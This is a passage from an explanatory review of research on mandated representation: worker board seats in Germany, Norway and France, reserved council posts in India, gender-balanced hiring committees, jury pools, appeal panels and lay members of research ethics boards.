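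They then used the 30-employee threshold to isolate the effect of the seats. Among people whose companies had stayed on the same side of the threshold for two years, the share with a worker on the board rose from about 8% just below it to 16% just above. Wages were 0.9% lower just above the threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test is weak because the law changed representation for only about nine workers in a hundred, so even if a worker director raised wages by 10%, average wages at the threshold would rise by only 0.9%.

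A second comparison avoids this problem. It covered about 19,000 workers at 789 companies that adopted worker directors for the first time, with companies that adopted them later as the control group. Pay did not change significantly in the following years. However, companies and their workers influenced the timing of adoption, so it was less arbitrary than a legal cutoff. The two Norwegian tests have different weaknesses but their results agree, which makes a large effect on wages unlikely.

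France helps test whether these results depend on friendly labour relations. A 2015 law required private companies with at least 1,000 employees to seat one worker director, or two on boards of twelve or more. French unions and employers are often hostile to each other, and both had opposed the idea. In *A Seat at the Table*, Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) compared companies just above and below the threshold, before and after the law. They used the earlier years to separate the law's effect from that of a stricter rule on collective dismissals, which had applied at the same threshold since 2002. They found no clear effect on wages and no harm to company performance. In most versions of the analysis, the share of staff on fixed-term contracts fell by 1 to 2 percentage points from a base of about 5%, a change that one or two directors could not have forced through a vote.

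### Why pay barely moves

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), an overview of this research, offers three explanations for the small effects. Worker directors are almost always in the minority, and many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Unions, labour law and cooperative habits may also already deal with the problems that board seats would address.

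Jäger and colleagues used the German data to test whether other institutions leave worker directors little to do. If union agreements already fix wages, worker directors should affect pay more in industries where fewer companies have such agreements. In those industries the estimated effect on pay was still within half a percent of zero. German workers can also elect a works council, which has rights over matters such as working hours and dismissal procedures at their workplace. If works councils make worker directors redundant, the directors should have more effect in industries where councils are rare. Instead, the estimated pay gains were larger in industries where councils are common, at about 3 to 4%, though these could be due to chance. Most German worker directors also sit on a works council, and what they learn on the board may help them negotiate for the council.

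Cooperation is harder to assess. Most votes on German supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, worker directors often defer to shareholder representatives because workers benefit when the company does well. But votes may also be unanimous because executives had already changed the plan to avoid an objection. The French results suggest that cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, since worker directors did not affect wages there either.

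The remaining possible explanation is that workers lack the votes. No modern study has compared a worker minority with full parity, but an older one comes close. Jan Svejnar found in 1981 that wages in German iron, steel and mining rose by about 6% relative to other industries after the 1951 law gave workers half the seats. He had only industry averages, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that happened to steel and coal in those years. Still, the 1994 comparison rules out a gain that large for a one-third share. Two bills that US senators proposed in 2018 would have given workers 33 to 40% of board seats, according to Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, so shareholders would have kept a majority under those too.

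### Income, risk and investment

Older research held that worker seats transfer income from shareholders, even without a majority. Gorton and Schmid (2002), in *Class Struggle Inside the Firm*, found that German companies with near-parity worker representation traded at a 26% discount to those with one-third representation. They concluded that employees redirected the surplus towards themselves. If so, the chair's casting vote protects shareholders much less than it appears to.

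There are two reasons to doubt a transfer on that scale. First, according to Blandhol and colleagues, the version that Gorton and Schmid (2004) published later found no significant effect on average wages, so any transfer would have to take another form, such as keeping more people employed. Second, a company that stood to lose a quarter of its value under near-parity would have a strong reason to avoid it by staying below 2,000 employees, but Blandhol and colleagues cite several studies that found no sign of companies doing so.

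Worker directors may instead shift risk from workers to shareholders. Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025), in *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees*, studied the 1976 law and found that labour costs became less responsive to revenue. A company with revenue of 100, a wage bill of 50 and other costs of 40 makes a profit of 10. If revenue falls to 95 and other costs stay at 40, profit drops to 7.5 if the wage bill falls in proportion to revenue, but to 5 if it stays at 50. Shareholders do correspondingly better in good years, so workers' income becomes more secure but doesn't necessarily rise on average. Investors may still pay less for the riskier shares, which could account for part of Gorton and Schmid's discount.

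The fall in job losses in Finland fits this account. In Norway, when a company's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% if workers sat on the board and by 0.9% if they did not. This evidence is less helpful because Blandhol and colleagues attribute the difference to company size and unions.

Supporters of codetermination also argue that it raises investment, because worker directors exchange information with managers and care about the company's long-term survival. *Sustainable corporate boards* (Baechler, Boco and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical argument that employee directors limit how much information insiders can withhold from the rest of the board. Evidence from Finland supports the claim about information, since productivity rose there even though few worker representatives could vote. The evidence on investment is weaker. Scarpino's *Economic Democracy at Work* found slightly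 more investment at codetermined German companies in 2023 and 2024, but it used a simple comparison of companies with and without worker directors, which in Norway produced a misleading 16% wage gap.

Even if investment does rise, shareholders may not want it. Worker directors could prefer a new plant to a larger dividend because it provides jobs, and executives could prefer it because they would run a bigger company. Jäger and colleagues had no data on dividends, so they could not tell whether the extra machines and buildings came at the owners' expense.

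## Village council leaders in India: seats reserved by rotation

Worker directors usually lack the votes to win, so their small effect on pay may be weak evidence of what a quota with more power could do. In Indian villages, the quota reserves the leader's post itself. Village councils spend public money rather than supervise a company or a profession, so they are not strictly oversight bodies. They belong in the comparison because they provide one of the cleanest natural experiments on mandated representation. Officials reserve the leadership posts by a rule that works much like a lottery, and researchers can visit the villages and count what the councils built.

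A council covers about 10,000 people in 5 to 15 villages. It looks after local roads, wells and public buildings, and decides who receives certain welfare benefits. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 gave councils more control over this spending and required states to reserve council seats and a third of chiefs' posts for women. States also reserve chiefs' posts, in proportion to population, for two officially listed sets of disadvantaged groups: the Scheduled Castes, whom other Hindus once treated as untouchable, and the Scheduled Tribes.

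The leader posts reserved for women rotate among the councils. At one election, every third council on the official list has a reserved post, starting with the first council. At the next election, the count starts with the second council, and so on. Chattopadhyay and Duflo rebuilt the list for one district of West Bengal from the councils' serial numbers and confirmed that officials had followed the rule.

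### What women chiefs built

Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum, a farming district of West Bengal, in 2000, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poorer and drier district of Rajasthan, in 2002. In each village they mapped the wells, roads and other facilities with residents and asked them which ones the council had built or repaired in roughly the previous two years.

To find out what women and men wanted, they recorded the requests and complaints that each had brought to the council in the previous six months. Making a request takes time and effort, so it is a more credible sign of what people want than an answer to a survey, where they may say what sounds respectable. For each type of facility, the measure of disagreement between the sexes was

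D = (share of women's requests) − (share of men's requests)

If women chiefs act on women's priorities, reserved councils should provide more where D is positive and less where it is negative. The table gives shares of requests about public works.

| District and facility | Women's requests | Men's requests | Councils reserved for a woman chief | Other councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
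| Birbhum, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Birbhum, education | 6% | 12% | 0.06 council-run centres per village | 0.12 |
| Birbhum, irrigation | 4% | 20% | 3.0 facilities built or repaired per village | 3.4 |
| Udaipur, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per village | 4.7 |
| Udaipur, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% of villages had good roads | 98% |

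Spending moved towards women's requests on everything except irrigation, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The result for roads is the most persuasive. In Birbhum, women did most of the paid labour on road works, so they had a reason to want more of them. In Udaipur, both sexes did this work, but men also needed the roads to travel in search of jobs. Women chiefs improved the roads in Birbhum and let them deteriorate in Udaipur. If women chiefs had differed from men only in being more honest or energetic, roads should have improved in both districts.

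The education result shows that a group's preferences can be hard to guess. In Birbhum, men asked for schooling more often than women did, though an outsider might have expected women chiefs to favour it. Informal education centres, for children who did not attend school, existed in 67% of councils with women chiefs and 82% of other councils.

### Whether it was because they were women

The women in reserved posts in Birbhum differed from other chiefs in many ways besides sex. They had 7.1 years of schooling on average, compared with 9.9, and were more often poor. None had been chief before. About 43% said their husbands helped them with the job, and villagers used the term "shadow Pradhan" for a chief who was a front for someone else. But if husbands had been making the decisions, spending should have followed men's requests.

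Chattopadhyay and Duflo used other parts of the reservation system to test three remaining explanations for the difference in water facilities: the women chiefs' inexperience, their poor prospects of re-election and their poverty. To test inexperience, they compared councils reserved for women with councils that had no reserved chief's post but had to pick a new chief because the previous one had lost his own council seat to the women's quota. The councils reserved for women still built or repaired 8.4 more water facilities per village, close to the difference of 9.1 in the full sample. The gap was 10.1 when the comparison was with chiefs whose posts would be reserved for women at the next election, so poor prospects of re-election do not explain it. It was 10.6 among councils whose chiefs all had to come from a Scheduled Caste or Tribe, where the women and men had similar economic backgrounds.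 Each comparison uses fewer councils than the full sample and is less precise, but none suggests that any of the three explanations is the cause.

Women chiefs were also no more responsive than male chiefs to the specific complaints women made in their own villages. They built more wells even where local women had not asked for them especially often. This suggests that they acted on priorities they shared with other women, which fits Mansbridge's point that such representatives need little monitoring.

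A later survey in Rajasthan and Bihar, reported in Dunning and Nilekani's *Online Appendix* (2012), supports only part of this picture. India's national employment scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of minimum-wage work a year. Where the chief's post was reserved for a woman, 24% of women had received a job through the scheme, compared with 16% elsewhere. But women were no more likely to think the council shared their top spending priority. In Udaipur, they were 15 percentage points less likely to think so, though this difference could be due to chance. Opinions about a council's priorities are a weaker measure than a count of its wells, so this result does not overturn the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to assume the finding holds in every district and decade.

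### Caste quotas for the same post

Quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes also apply to the chief's post, but they seem to have done less for the people they were meant to help. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied 512 councils in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. Officials there rank councils by a measure such as the number of Scheduled Caste seats, then work down the list from one election to the next, reserving the chief's post. Councils that are close together on the list can therefore have the post reserved at different times. In one part of Karnataka, the councils of Venkataiahna Chatra and Badanaguppe each had four Scheduled Caste seats, but the post was reserved from 2002 in the first and from 2005 in the second.

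Dunning and Nilekani compared such near-neighbours. Villagers from Scheduled Castes and Tribes were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to have received a job or benefit from the council in the past year under a reserved chief, according to Kopas's summary in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* The margin of error is about plus or minus 7 points. About 27% of these villagers received something without a quota, so the data are consistent with no gain or with a gain of almost a third. Records of spending on housing and employment schemes also showed no significant difference.

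Dunning and Nilekani report that the quota made villagers from Scheduled Castes and Tribes about 10 percentage points more likely to say that their groups received priority in the council's spending, but not measurably more likely to receive anything themselves. A researcher who asked only about perceptions would have concluded that the quota worked.

Political parties may explain why so little changed. Most Indian states ban displays of party affiliation in village elections, but parties pay for many campaigns, and 72% of those surveyed could name their chief's party. Many parties draw support from several castes, so a chief who favours their own caste may anger party colleagues. Members of the chief's party were 11.5 percentage points more likely than other villagers to receive a job or benefit in Karnataka, and 2 to 3 points more likely in the other two states.

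That comparison is weaker than the one for quotas, because nobody assigns party membership at random. Members may be better connected people who would have done well under any chief. When Dunning and Nilekani sorted villagers by the party they felt closest to, instead of by membership, the advantage was no longer significant. They also ran an experiment in which villagers heard a speech by a fictitious candidate whose caste and party varied at random. A shared party won the candidate more votes than a shared caste did, and both raised villagers' expectations of a benefit by about the same amount. Party loyalty clearly matters to voters, but the evidence that it decides who gets the benefits is only suggestive.

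### Reserved seats in legislatures

India also reserves seats in parliament and the state assemblies for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Only members of the designated group can stand in a reserved constituency, but everyone living there can vote. Jensenius (2015), in *Development from representation?*, matched reserved constituencies with unreserved ones that had looked similar in 1971, using more than 3,100 constituencies in 15 states. She found no detectable difference after 30 years of quotas, either in overall development or in how much Scheduled Castes had gained.

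Her interviews with politicians and civil servants pointed to party power and electoral incentives. Scheduled Caste (SC) voters are usually a minority even in reserved constituencies, and some legislators told her they avoided directing funds to their own group for fear that other voters would brand them "too SC".

Comparisons between constituencies can miss the effects of statewide policies. If reserved members persuade an assembly to fund scholarships for Scheduled Caste children across the state, children in every constituency gain and the comparison shows no difference. Comparisons between states avoid this problem. Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, found that states with a larger share of reserved seats directed more transfers to the groups those seats were reserved for. Chin and Prakash, using data on 16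 states from 1960 to 2000, found that reserving more seats for Scheduled Tribes reduced poverty, while reserving more for Scheduled Castes had no effect. States differ in many ways that villages in one district do not, so these results are less secure than those from the village councils.

Outside India, the evidence on legislatures mostly concerns women. Clayton and colleagues note that gender quotas now help to elect most of the world's legislatures. In a review of Ana Catalano Weeks's 2022 book *Making Gender Salient*, Clayton notes that much research on gender and politics has asked whether these laws change policy. The question is harder to answer than in Indian villages because countries choose whether and when to adopt a quota, with no rotation rule to separate the law's effect from the effect of the politics that produced it.

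### Permanent quotas in tribal areas

The clearest gains from an ethnic quota come from India's Scheduled Areas, districts with large tribal populations that the government has chosen for special protection since independence. A 1996 law reserved every council chief's post there, and at least half the ordinary seats, for members of Scheduled Tribes. These posts do not rotate. States held their first elections under the law between 2000 and 2010.

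*Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2020) compares about 33,000 villages within 10 kilometres of either side of a Scheduled Area's border. In 2013, Scheduled Tribes on the reserved side received 24% more days of work from the national employment scheme, or about 1,040 extra days per council. People outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes received 12.5% fewer. Total days of work did not change. The data show no change for Scheduled Castes either, although a loss of up to about 10% would have been hard to detect. Gulzar and colleagues report in the published version that benefits moved closer to each group's share of the population. Villages on the reserved side were also 3 percentage points more likely to have gained a road under a national building programme.

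The border dates largely from colonial times and was not drawn at random, so villages on the two sides could have differed before the quota. Census data from 2001 show mostly small differences, and the gap in road building opened only after the first reserved elections, which makes an older cause less likely. It is harder to rule out other effects of the 1996 law, which followed an official commission's call to give tribal communities broader power over their own affairs.

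Nearly all of the gain in workdays came in villages where Scheduled Tribes were not the largest group. Where they were the largest group, they could probably have elected a Scheduled Tribe leader without a quota, so it had less to change.

### Why the results differ

The reserved post in Chattopadhyay and Duflo's study is that of council chief. The chief has little formal power over votes, since councils decide by majority and the chief has no veto, but is the only full-time member and holds the office hours at which villagers make requests. In Birbhum, women were about twice as likely to have brought a request or complaint when the chief was a woman. Women were guaranteed a third of the ordinary seats in both reserved and unreserved councils, so the extra wells reflect the added effect of having a woman as chief.

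Every council in the study had ordinary seats reserved for women, so the effect of those seats on spending is unknown. In Udaipur, more women came to village meetings when their village's ordinary seat was reserved for a woman, but having a woman chief made no difference to attendance.

The kind of decision may matter more than the chair in explaining why the results for women and castes differ. The chair alone cannot explain the difference, because Dunning and Nilekani studied reserved chairs too. Chattopadhyay and Duflo measured what councils built, while Dunning and Nilekani mostly measured who received benefits. A woman chief who prefers wells to irrigation can build wells that men will also use, but a Scheduled Caste chief who gives the council's jobs to Scheduled Caste workers takes those jobs from other voters.

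Even so, the two quotas may differ less in their effects than they appear to. Dunning and Nilekani measured several of the same outcomes for both. The share of people who had received a job or benefit from the council rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points for women and 1.6 points for Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and neither gain was statistically significant. The estimates for jobs from the national employment scheme were further apart, at 8.2 and 3.4 points. Only the gain for women was significant, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that one quota worked better than the other.

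Party discipline is also an incomplete explanation. In Birbhum, the communist-led Left Front held 69% of both the chiefs' posts reserved for women and the unreserved ones, yet reservation still changed spending. Parties may more readily tolerate a chief who moves money from irrigation to wells than one who moves jobs from their supporters to someone else's.

Rotation adds to the pressure on Scheduled Caste chiefs, who must usually face an open contest to keep the post. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, found that Scheduled Caste candidates were no more likely to win a formerly reserved seat than one that had never been reserved. These chiefs therefore have good reason to please the party and voters from other castes. Chiefs in the Scheduled Areas, whose seats stay reserved, don't face this problem, which may help explain why tribal quotas achieved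 more. It is probably not the main reason, because the gains should then have grown as chiefs built up a following, and Gulzar and colleagues found smaller gains in states that had held more elections under the quota.

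## Small panels: hiring committees, juries and appeal courts

Small panels are often easier to study than village councils, where researchers can count the wells built but rarely know how members voted. Hiring committees, juries and appeal courts decide many similar cases, their members are often chosen by lottery or rota, and some record each member's vote. One person is also a large share of a group of three or six, so the effect of adding a member should be easier to detect.

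Only one of the main studies below evaluates a quota, which France imposed on academic hiring committees in 2015. The others compare panels whose members differed largely by chance. They can isolate the effect of an added woman or Black member on a decision, but they do not measure any reaction to a quota.

### France's hiring committees

French universities form a new committee for each academic post. It has 8 to 20 members, at least half of them from outside the university. Its president has broad powers over who joins and breaks ties. The committee interviews a shortlist and ranks the candidates it considers good enough. The university offers the post to the first on the list, then to the second if the first declines. Since January 2015, women and men have each had to make up at least 40% of the committee, though maths and political science had lower minimums at first. The rule does not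 apply to presidents or candidates.

In *Gender Quotas in Hiring Committees*, Deschamps (2018) studied 455 committees and 1,548 candidates at three universities between 2009 and 2018. Deschamps compared fields whose committees had averaged less than 40% women at a given university with fields that already met the quota, before and after 2015. Women's share of committee seats rose from 39% to 47% after the reform, but their share of presidencies stayed at 30%. Economics committees went from 31% women to 47%, while psychology committees were already half women.

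Committees in the affected fields began to rank women lower, relative to the other fields. The estimates imply that a woman who would otherwise have had an even chance of ranking above a particular man had a 25 to 31% chance after the reform. Deschamps compares the effect to a fall of four standard deviations in the h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite the work. That figure is so large partly because the h-index seems to have mattered little to these committees. A doctorate from the hiring university helped a candidate slightly more than an h-index one standard deviation higher did.

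The effect on the number of women hired is much less certain. After the reform, the committees in this part of the analysis ranked 78 women and 118 men first. Deschamps's model implies that without the reform they would have ranked 90 women first, or 15% more. But the model also predicts 68 with the reform, ten below the true figure, so its error is nearly as large as the estimated effect. Deschamps also gives a figure of 38%, assuming that women would have kept the gains they made after 2015 in fields that already met the quota.

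Those gains widen the measured gap between the two groups, and they are hard to explain because the reform barely changed the committees in those fields. The affected fields had also tended to favour women just before the reform, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. But Deschamps found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before 2015. In a seminar abstract, Deschamps equates the effect with a fall of 3 percentage points in the share of women recruited. In the published version, Deschamps (2024) again finds that women's chances of being hired fell significantly in the affected fields. The study is good evidence that the quota did not help women there, but the size of the harm is less certain.

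The harm appeared almost entirely in committees with male presidents, which suggests that men changed their behaviour. But women led fewer than a third of committees, and presidents were not assigned at random. The difference between male-led and female-led committees was clear for first place but at best marginally significant for the full rankings. Committees almost always approve their final ranking unanimously, so Deschamps could not see which members had opposed women candidates. Weaker applicants or evaluators are an unlikely cause, because neither the share of women applying nor the committee members' publication records changed noticeably.

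The quota also took up women's time. Sitting on a committee takes about a week and mostly does not count towards promotion, according to Stockholm University's *Study Reveals Gender Quotas in Academic Hiring May Hinder Women's Chances*.

### Random draws in Italy and Spain

*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) used far more data and a real lottery. It covered 100,000 applications for associate and full professorships in Italy and Spain, assessed by 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Having more women on a committee increased neither the number nor the quality of the women who passed. According to Deschamps, committees with more women passed fewer women, except for full professorships in Spain.

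Bagues and colleagues used individual voting reports to find out why. Women evaluators were not significantly more favourable to women candidates than men were, but men became less favourable to women candidates once a woman joined the committee. This supports Deschamps's suspicion that men's behaviour explains the French result. It also makes resentment of the quota a less convincing explanation, because these men were responding to women picked by lottery. Deschamps makes the same point to Stockholm University.

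One possible reason is what psychologists call licensing. Chemistry World's *Study finds female assessors on tenure committees less likely to appoint women* explains that an all-male panel may take extra care not to look biased, while men who sit with a woman may feel freer to criticise women applicants. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Does the gender composition of scientific committees matter?* raises a related possibility, that men leave fairness between the sexes to the women on the committee.

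Men may also compensate for a bias they expect from their women colleagues. Suppose five evaluators score each candidate out of 100, and the four men expect the one woman to add 10 points to every woman candidate's score. If each man takes 2.5 points off those candidates' scores and she does add 10, their average scores stay the same. If she adds nothing, each woman candidate's average score falls by 2 points. Women evaluators in Italy and Spain did not noticeably favour women, so men who compensated would have left women candidates worse off than an all-male committee would.

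Other hiring studies have found the opposite. Maria De Paola and Vincenzo Scoppa studied appointments of economics and biology professors in Italy. According to Deschamps, they found that women's chances rose when a committee went from no women to one, but did not rise further with more. The economist Tatiana Mocanu studied a reform of public-sector hiring in Brazil and found that men on more gender-balanced committees became more favourable to women in the subjective stages of selection. Adding women to a hiring committee can therefore make the men on it either more or less favourable to women candidates.

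### A Black member in the jury pool

In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson reported that having even one Black person in the jury pool had a large effect on verdicts. They studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. Courts there call in a pool of potential jurors, and lawyers remove some of them before the final jury sits. The pool varies from day to day, so whether a defendant faces one with any Black members is largely a matter of luck.

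| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The gap in conviction rates between Black and white defendants disappeared when the jury pool had a Black member, partly because juries convicted more white defendants. Florida juries must be unanimous, so one juror blocking convictions could explain why juries convicted fewer Black defendants, but not why they convicted more white ones. Either how the jurors deliberated or who they were must also have changed.

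The study compares jury pools, and a Black member of the pool may never have sat on the jury. Lawyers can reject only a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. A prosecutor who uses one of these rejections on a Black candidate has one fewer to use on others, which can change the rest of the jury. The study is therefore strong evidence that the make-up of the pool affects verdicts, but it cannot separate a Black juror's influence on colleagues from the effects of jury selection.

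### Three-judge panels

On the US federal courts of appeals, three judges usually hear each case and decide it by majority. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, examined votes in 13 areas of law, including abortion, capital punishment and environmental protection. They asked whether women vote differently from men, and whether men vote differently when a woman is on their panel.

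Courts rotate judges between panels, but Boyd and colleagues do not treat the rotation as truly random, partly because judges in different regions differ in ideology. Women judges were also much more liberal than men on average, so differences in their votes could reflect ideology rather than sex. The researchers therefore matched votes by similar judges in similar cases. To estimate how sitting with a woman affected men, they first estimated each male judge's chance of doing so, given his characteristics and court. They then compared men with similar chances, some of whom had sat with a woman and some of whom had not.

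After matching, judges' sex affected decisions in only one area of law, sex discrimination by employers. Female judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable male judges to side with the person alleging discrimination. Male judges were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when a woman was on the panel.

With 13 areas to test, there is a roughly even chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level by luck. This is less of a worry than usual here, because earlier studies had found the same effect and sex discrimination is the area where most theories would predict one. The lack of effects in other areas is harder to interpret, because some had so few cases that a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. For abortion, for example, the analysis of male judges used only 270 votes.

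The change in the men's votes matters more to the outcome than the woman's own vote. Suppose a man sides with the worker 35% of the time and a woman 45% of the time, and each judge votes independently. A three-man panel finds for the worker in 28% of cases. Replacing one man with a woman raises this to 33% if the other two men vote as before, but to 46% if each becomes 13 points more likely to side with the worker. Real judges influence each other and rarely dissent, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

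Jonathan Kastellec's *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013) found a still larger effect in challenges to affirmative action programmes. Black judges were significantly more likely than other judges to uphold these programmes. Adding one Black judge to a panel with two non-Black judges made the panel almost certain to uphold the programme, even though the other two could have outvoted that judge. Few Black judges sat on these courts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

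### How one member changes other members' votes

A new member can shift colleagues' votes in several ways, and each would leave different traces in the records.

| Mechanism | Why colleagues change their votes | Evidence that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | The new member's arguments persuade them | Votes change between the start and end of discussion |
| Information | They trust the new member's knowledge of the subject | Votes change only where that knowledge is relevant |
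| Fear of dissent | They compromise to avoid an open disagreement | Votes change more when members can publish dissents |
| Compensation | They offset a bias they expect from the new member | Votes stop changing once they know the new member's score |
| Licensing | They worry less about looking biased | Votes change even when they know the new member's score |

The court data best distinguish the effect of information from that of simple advocacy. If women judges acted only as advocates for women, they should have voted differently from men on abortion and sexual harassment too, and their male colleagues would have had no particular reason to follow them. Boyd and colleagues therefore favour the information explanation. Many women judges had worked in a male-dominated profession, and *Trailblazers and Those That Followed* notes scholars' speculation that their own experience of discrimination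 shaped their votes.

Fear of dissent is harder to rule out. A dissenting opinion takes time to answer and can alert a higher court to weak reasoning, so two men might compromise to keep a woman from writing one. Boyd and colleagues could not test whether a man sitting with two women would also avoid dissenting, because such panels were too rare. They also could not measure what men learn from women colleagues over several years. A man who has permanently changed his mind will vote the same way on an all-male panel, so the measured effect of a woman's presence would be too small.

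For hiring, the Italian and Spanish voting reports can show that men's votes changed, which the French rankings cannot. To separate compensation from licensing, researchers would also need to know what the men believed about their women colleagues' votes. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by showing some evaluators a colleague's score before they gave their own.

### Why one seat helped in court and backfired in hiring

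The results probably differ partly because the new judges disagreed with their colleagues and the new evaluators did not. Women judges took a different view of sex discrimination, and Black judges of affirmative action. In Italy and Spain, women evaluators judged women candidates much as men did, so they had no distinct view to pass on. Similarly, in the 12 areas of law where Boyd and colleagues found no effect, women judges voted like men, and men did not respond to their presence. But a lack of disagreement would explain only why the extra women in hiring made no difference, not why men became harsher.

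The effect may also depend on why members think a colleague disagrees with them. A judge who has experienced discrimination at work plausibly knows something about it that her colleagues do not. Meta's Oversight Board relies on similar reasoning when it puts someone from the affected region on each content review panel. A woman physicist has no obvious advantage over a man in judging another physicist's papers, so men may attribute her support for a woman candidate to favouritism and try to offset it. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies measured what the men thought.

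The bodies also differ in how much of their reasoning is public. Appeal judges publish their reasons and can dissent publicly. A French hiring committee produces a ranked list that its members almost always endorse unanimously, so a man who marks women down has little to explain. Secrecy is not enough to cause a backlash, though, because Florida juries also deliberate in private and give no reasons, and they showed no backlash.

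No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the comparison mixes race with sex and Europe with the United States. The hiring committees that De Paola, Scoppa and Mocanu studied are probably the best place to look for the cause of the difference, because women on those committees helped women candidates, while the same kind of decision went against women candidates in France.

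## Community members on research ethics boards

Women judges may have swayed their male colleagues on sex discrimination because they knew something about it that the men did not. American law also reserves seats on research ethics boards for people without a scientific background and for people without ties to the institution that runs the board, but it does not specify what they should know or whom they should speak for.

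In the United States these boards are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. A researcher who wants to test a drug on patients sends the board the study's written plan, called a protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. Federally funded research on people needs this review, according to the National Academies, and so do the studies that companies use to get a drug approved.

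### One vote in ten

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to have at least five members. At least one must be mainly concerned with science, and at least one with something else. At least one must be neither affiliated with the institution nor an immediate relative of someone who is. Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that an office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has decided that one person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider. A board of four hospital doctors and a local schoolteacher would therefore satisfy these rules. Boards tend to call people like the teacher community members or lay members.

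A full meeting needs a quorum of more than half the members, including a nonscientist but not necessarily the unaffiliated member. If a hospital's own lawyer attends as the nonscientist, the board can approve a study with only insiders in the room. World Health Organization standards are stricter and require a layperson for a quorum, according to *COVID-19 and ethics in action*. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that the standards define a layperson as someone with no biomedical training and no affiliation with a research institution.

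An American board can approve a study only if a majority of the members present vote for it. Suppose a board of ten has one community member, who is also its only nonscientist. The table shows how much that member's vote can affect the outcome. The last column assumes that the other members vote independently and that each votes to approve 90% of the time.

| Members present | Votes needed to approve | Allies the community member needs to block a study | Chance that the community member's vote decides |
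|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 7.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.7% |

Members discuss a study before they vote, so their votes are not independent and these chances are only a rough guide. Still, the community member will rarely cast the deciding vote. This member has more formal power by being absent. Without a nonscientist the board has no quorum and can't approve anything at a full meeting, whereas a vote against a study can't block it unless at least two other members also vote against it.

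Counting refusals may also miss community members' influence. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that the ethics committee at a Thai university's faculty of tropical medicine turned down only 2% of clinical studies and 1% of others between 2010 and 2013. The committee approved 85% of clinical studies and 98% of the others with requests for revisions. If other boards work similarly, a community member's influence would mostly show up in the changes a board demands, such as a clearer consent form or a safer way to store data.

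### Seventeen recorded meetings

The best evidence on what community members do comes from recordings of IRB meetings. A team led by Charles Lidz recorded 20 meetings at 10 academic medical centres, covering 104 applications, according to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, used the 17 meetings that community members attended. The other three apparently had none present. The researchers coded the transcripts and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

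An IRB usually assigns each protocol to a primary reviewer, who leads the discussion of it, and often to a second or third reviewer. Community members were rarely primary reviewers and were hesitant to take on that role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members did in the same roles. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), an early report on the project, quotes a lay member who seemed to accept this, explaining that secondary reviews were for "the people that really should not be primary reviewers", such as laypeople, lawyers, pharmacists and nurses.

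The assignment matters because reviewers and chairs do most of the talking. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight large centres and found that members other than the chair and primary reviewers contributed little. Community members without an assigned role were an exception, playing a markedly greater part in the discussion than other unassigned members. But community members mostly spoke in that unassigned role, in which members rarely say much.

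Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards could do the work equally well. In some surveys, the average board has 15 members or more. Cutting a board of 15 to the legal minimum of five, while keeping one community member, would raise that member's share of the votes from 7% to 20%.

The community members also raised different subjects from their colleagues. Those assigned as reviewers were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality, while those not assigned concentrated more on what the consent form disclosed. According to the 2009 report, boards spent most of their attention on reducing risks and checking the quality of the research, and less than expected on the wording of consent forms. Community members may therefore have filled a gap, though their colleagues seem to have thought it less important.

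A survey of IRB members by William Rothstein and Linda Phuong casts some doubt on the finding about confidentiality. According to Klitzman, they found that unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to call confidentiality very important to them. Both results could be right, because the issues members raise in a transcript may differ from the ones they call important in a survey. A member who can't judge whether a dose is safe may ask who will see the data, because a layperson can answer that question.

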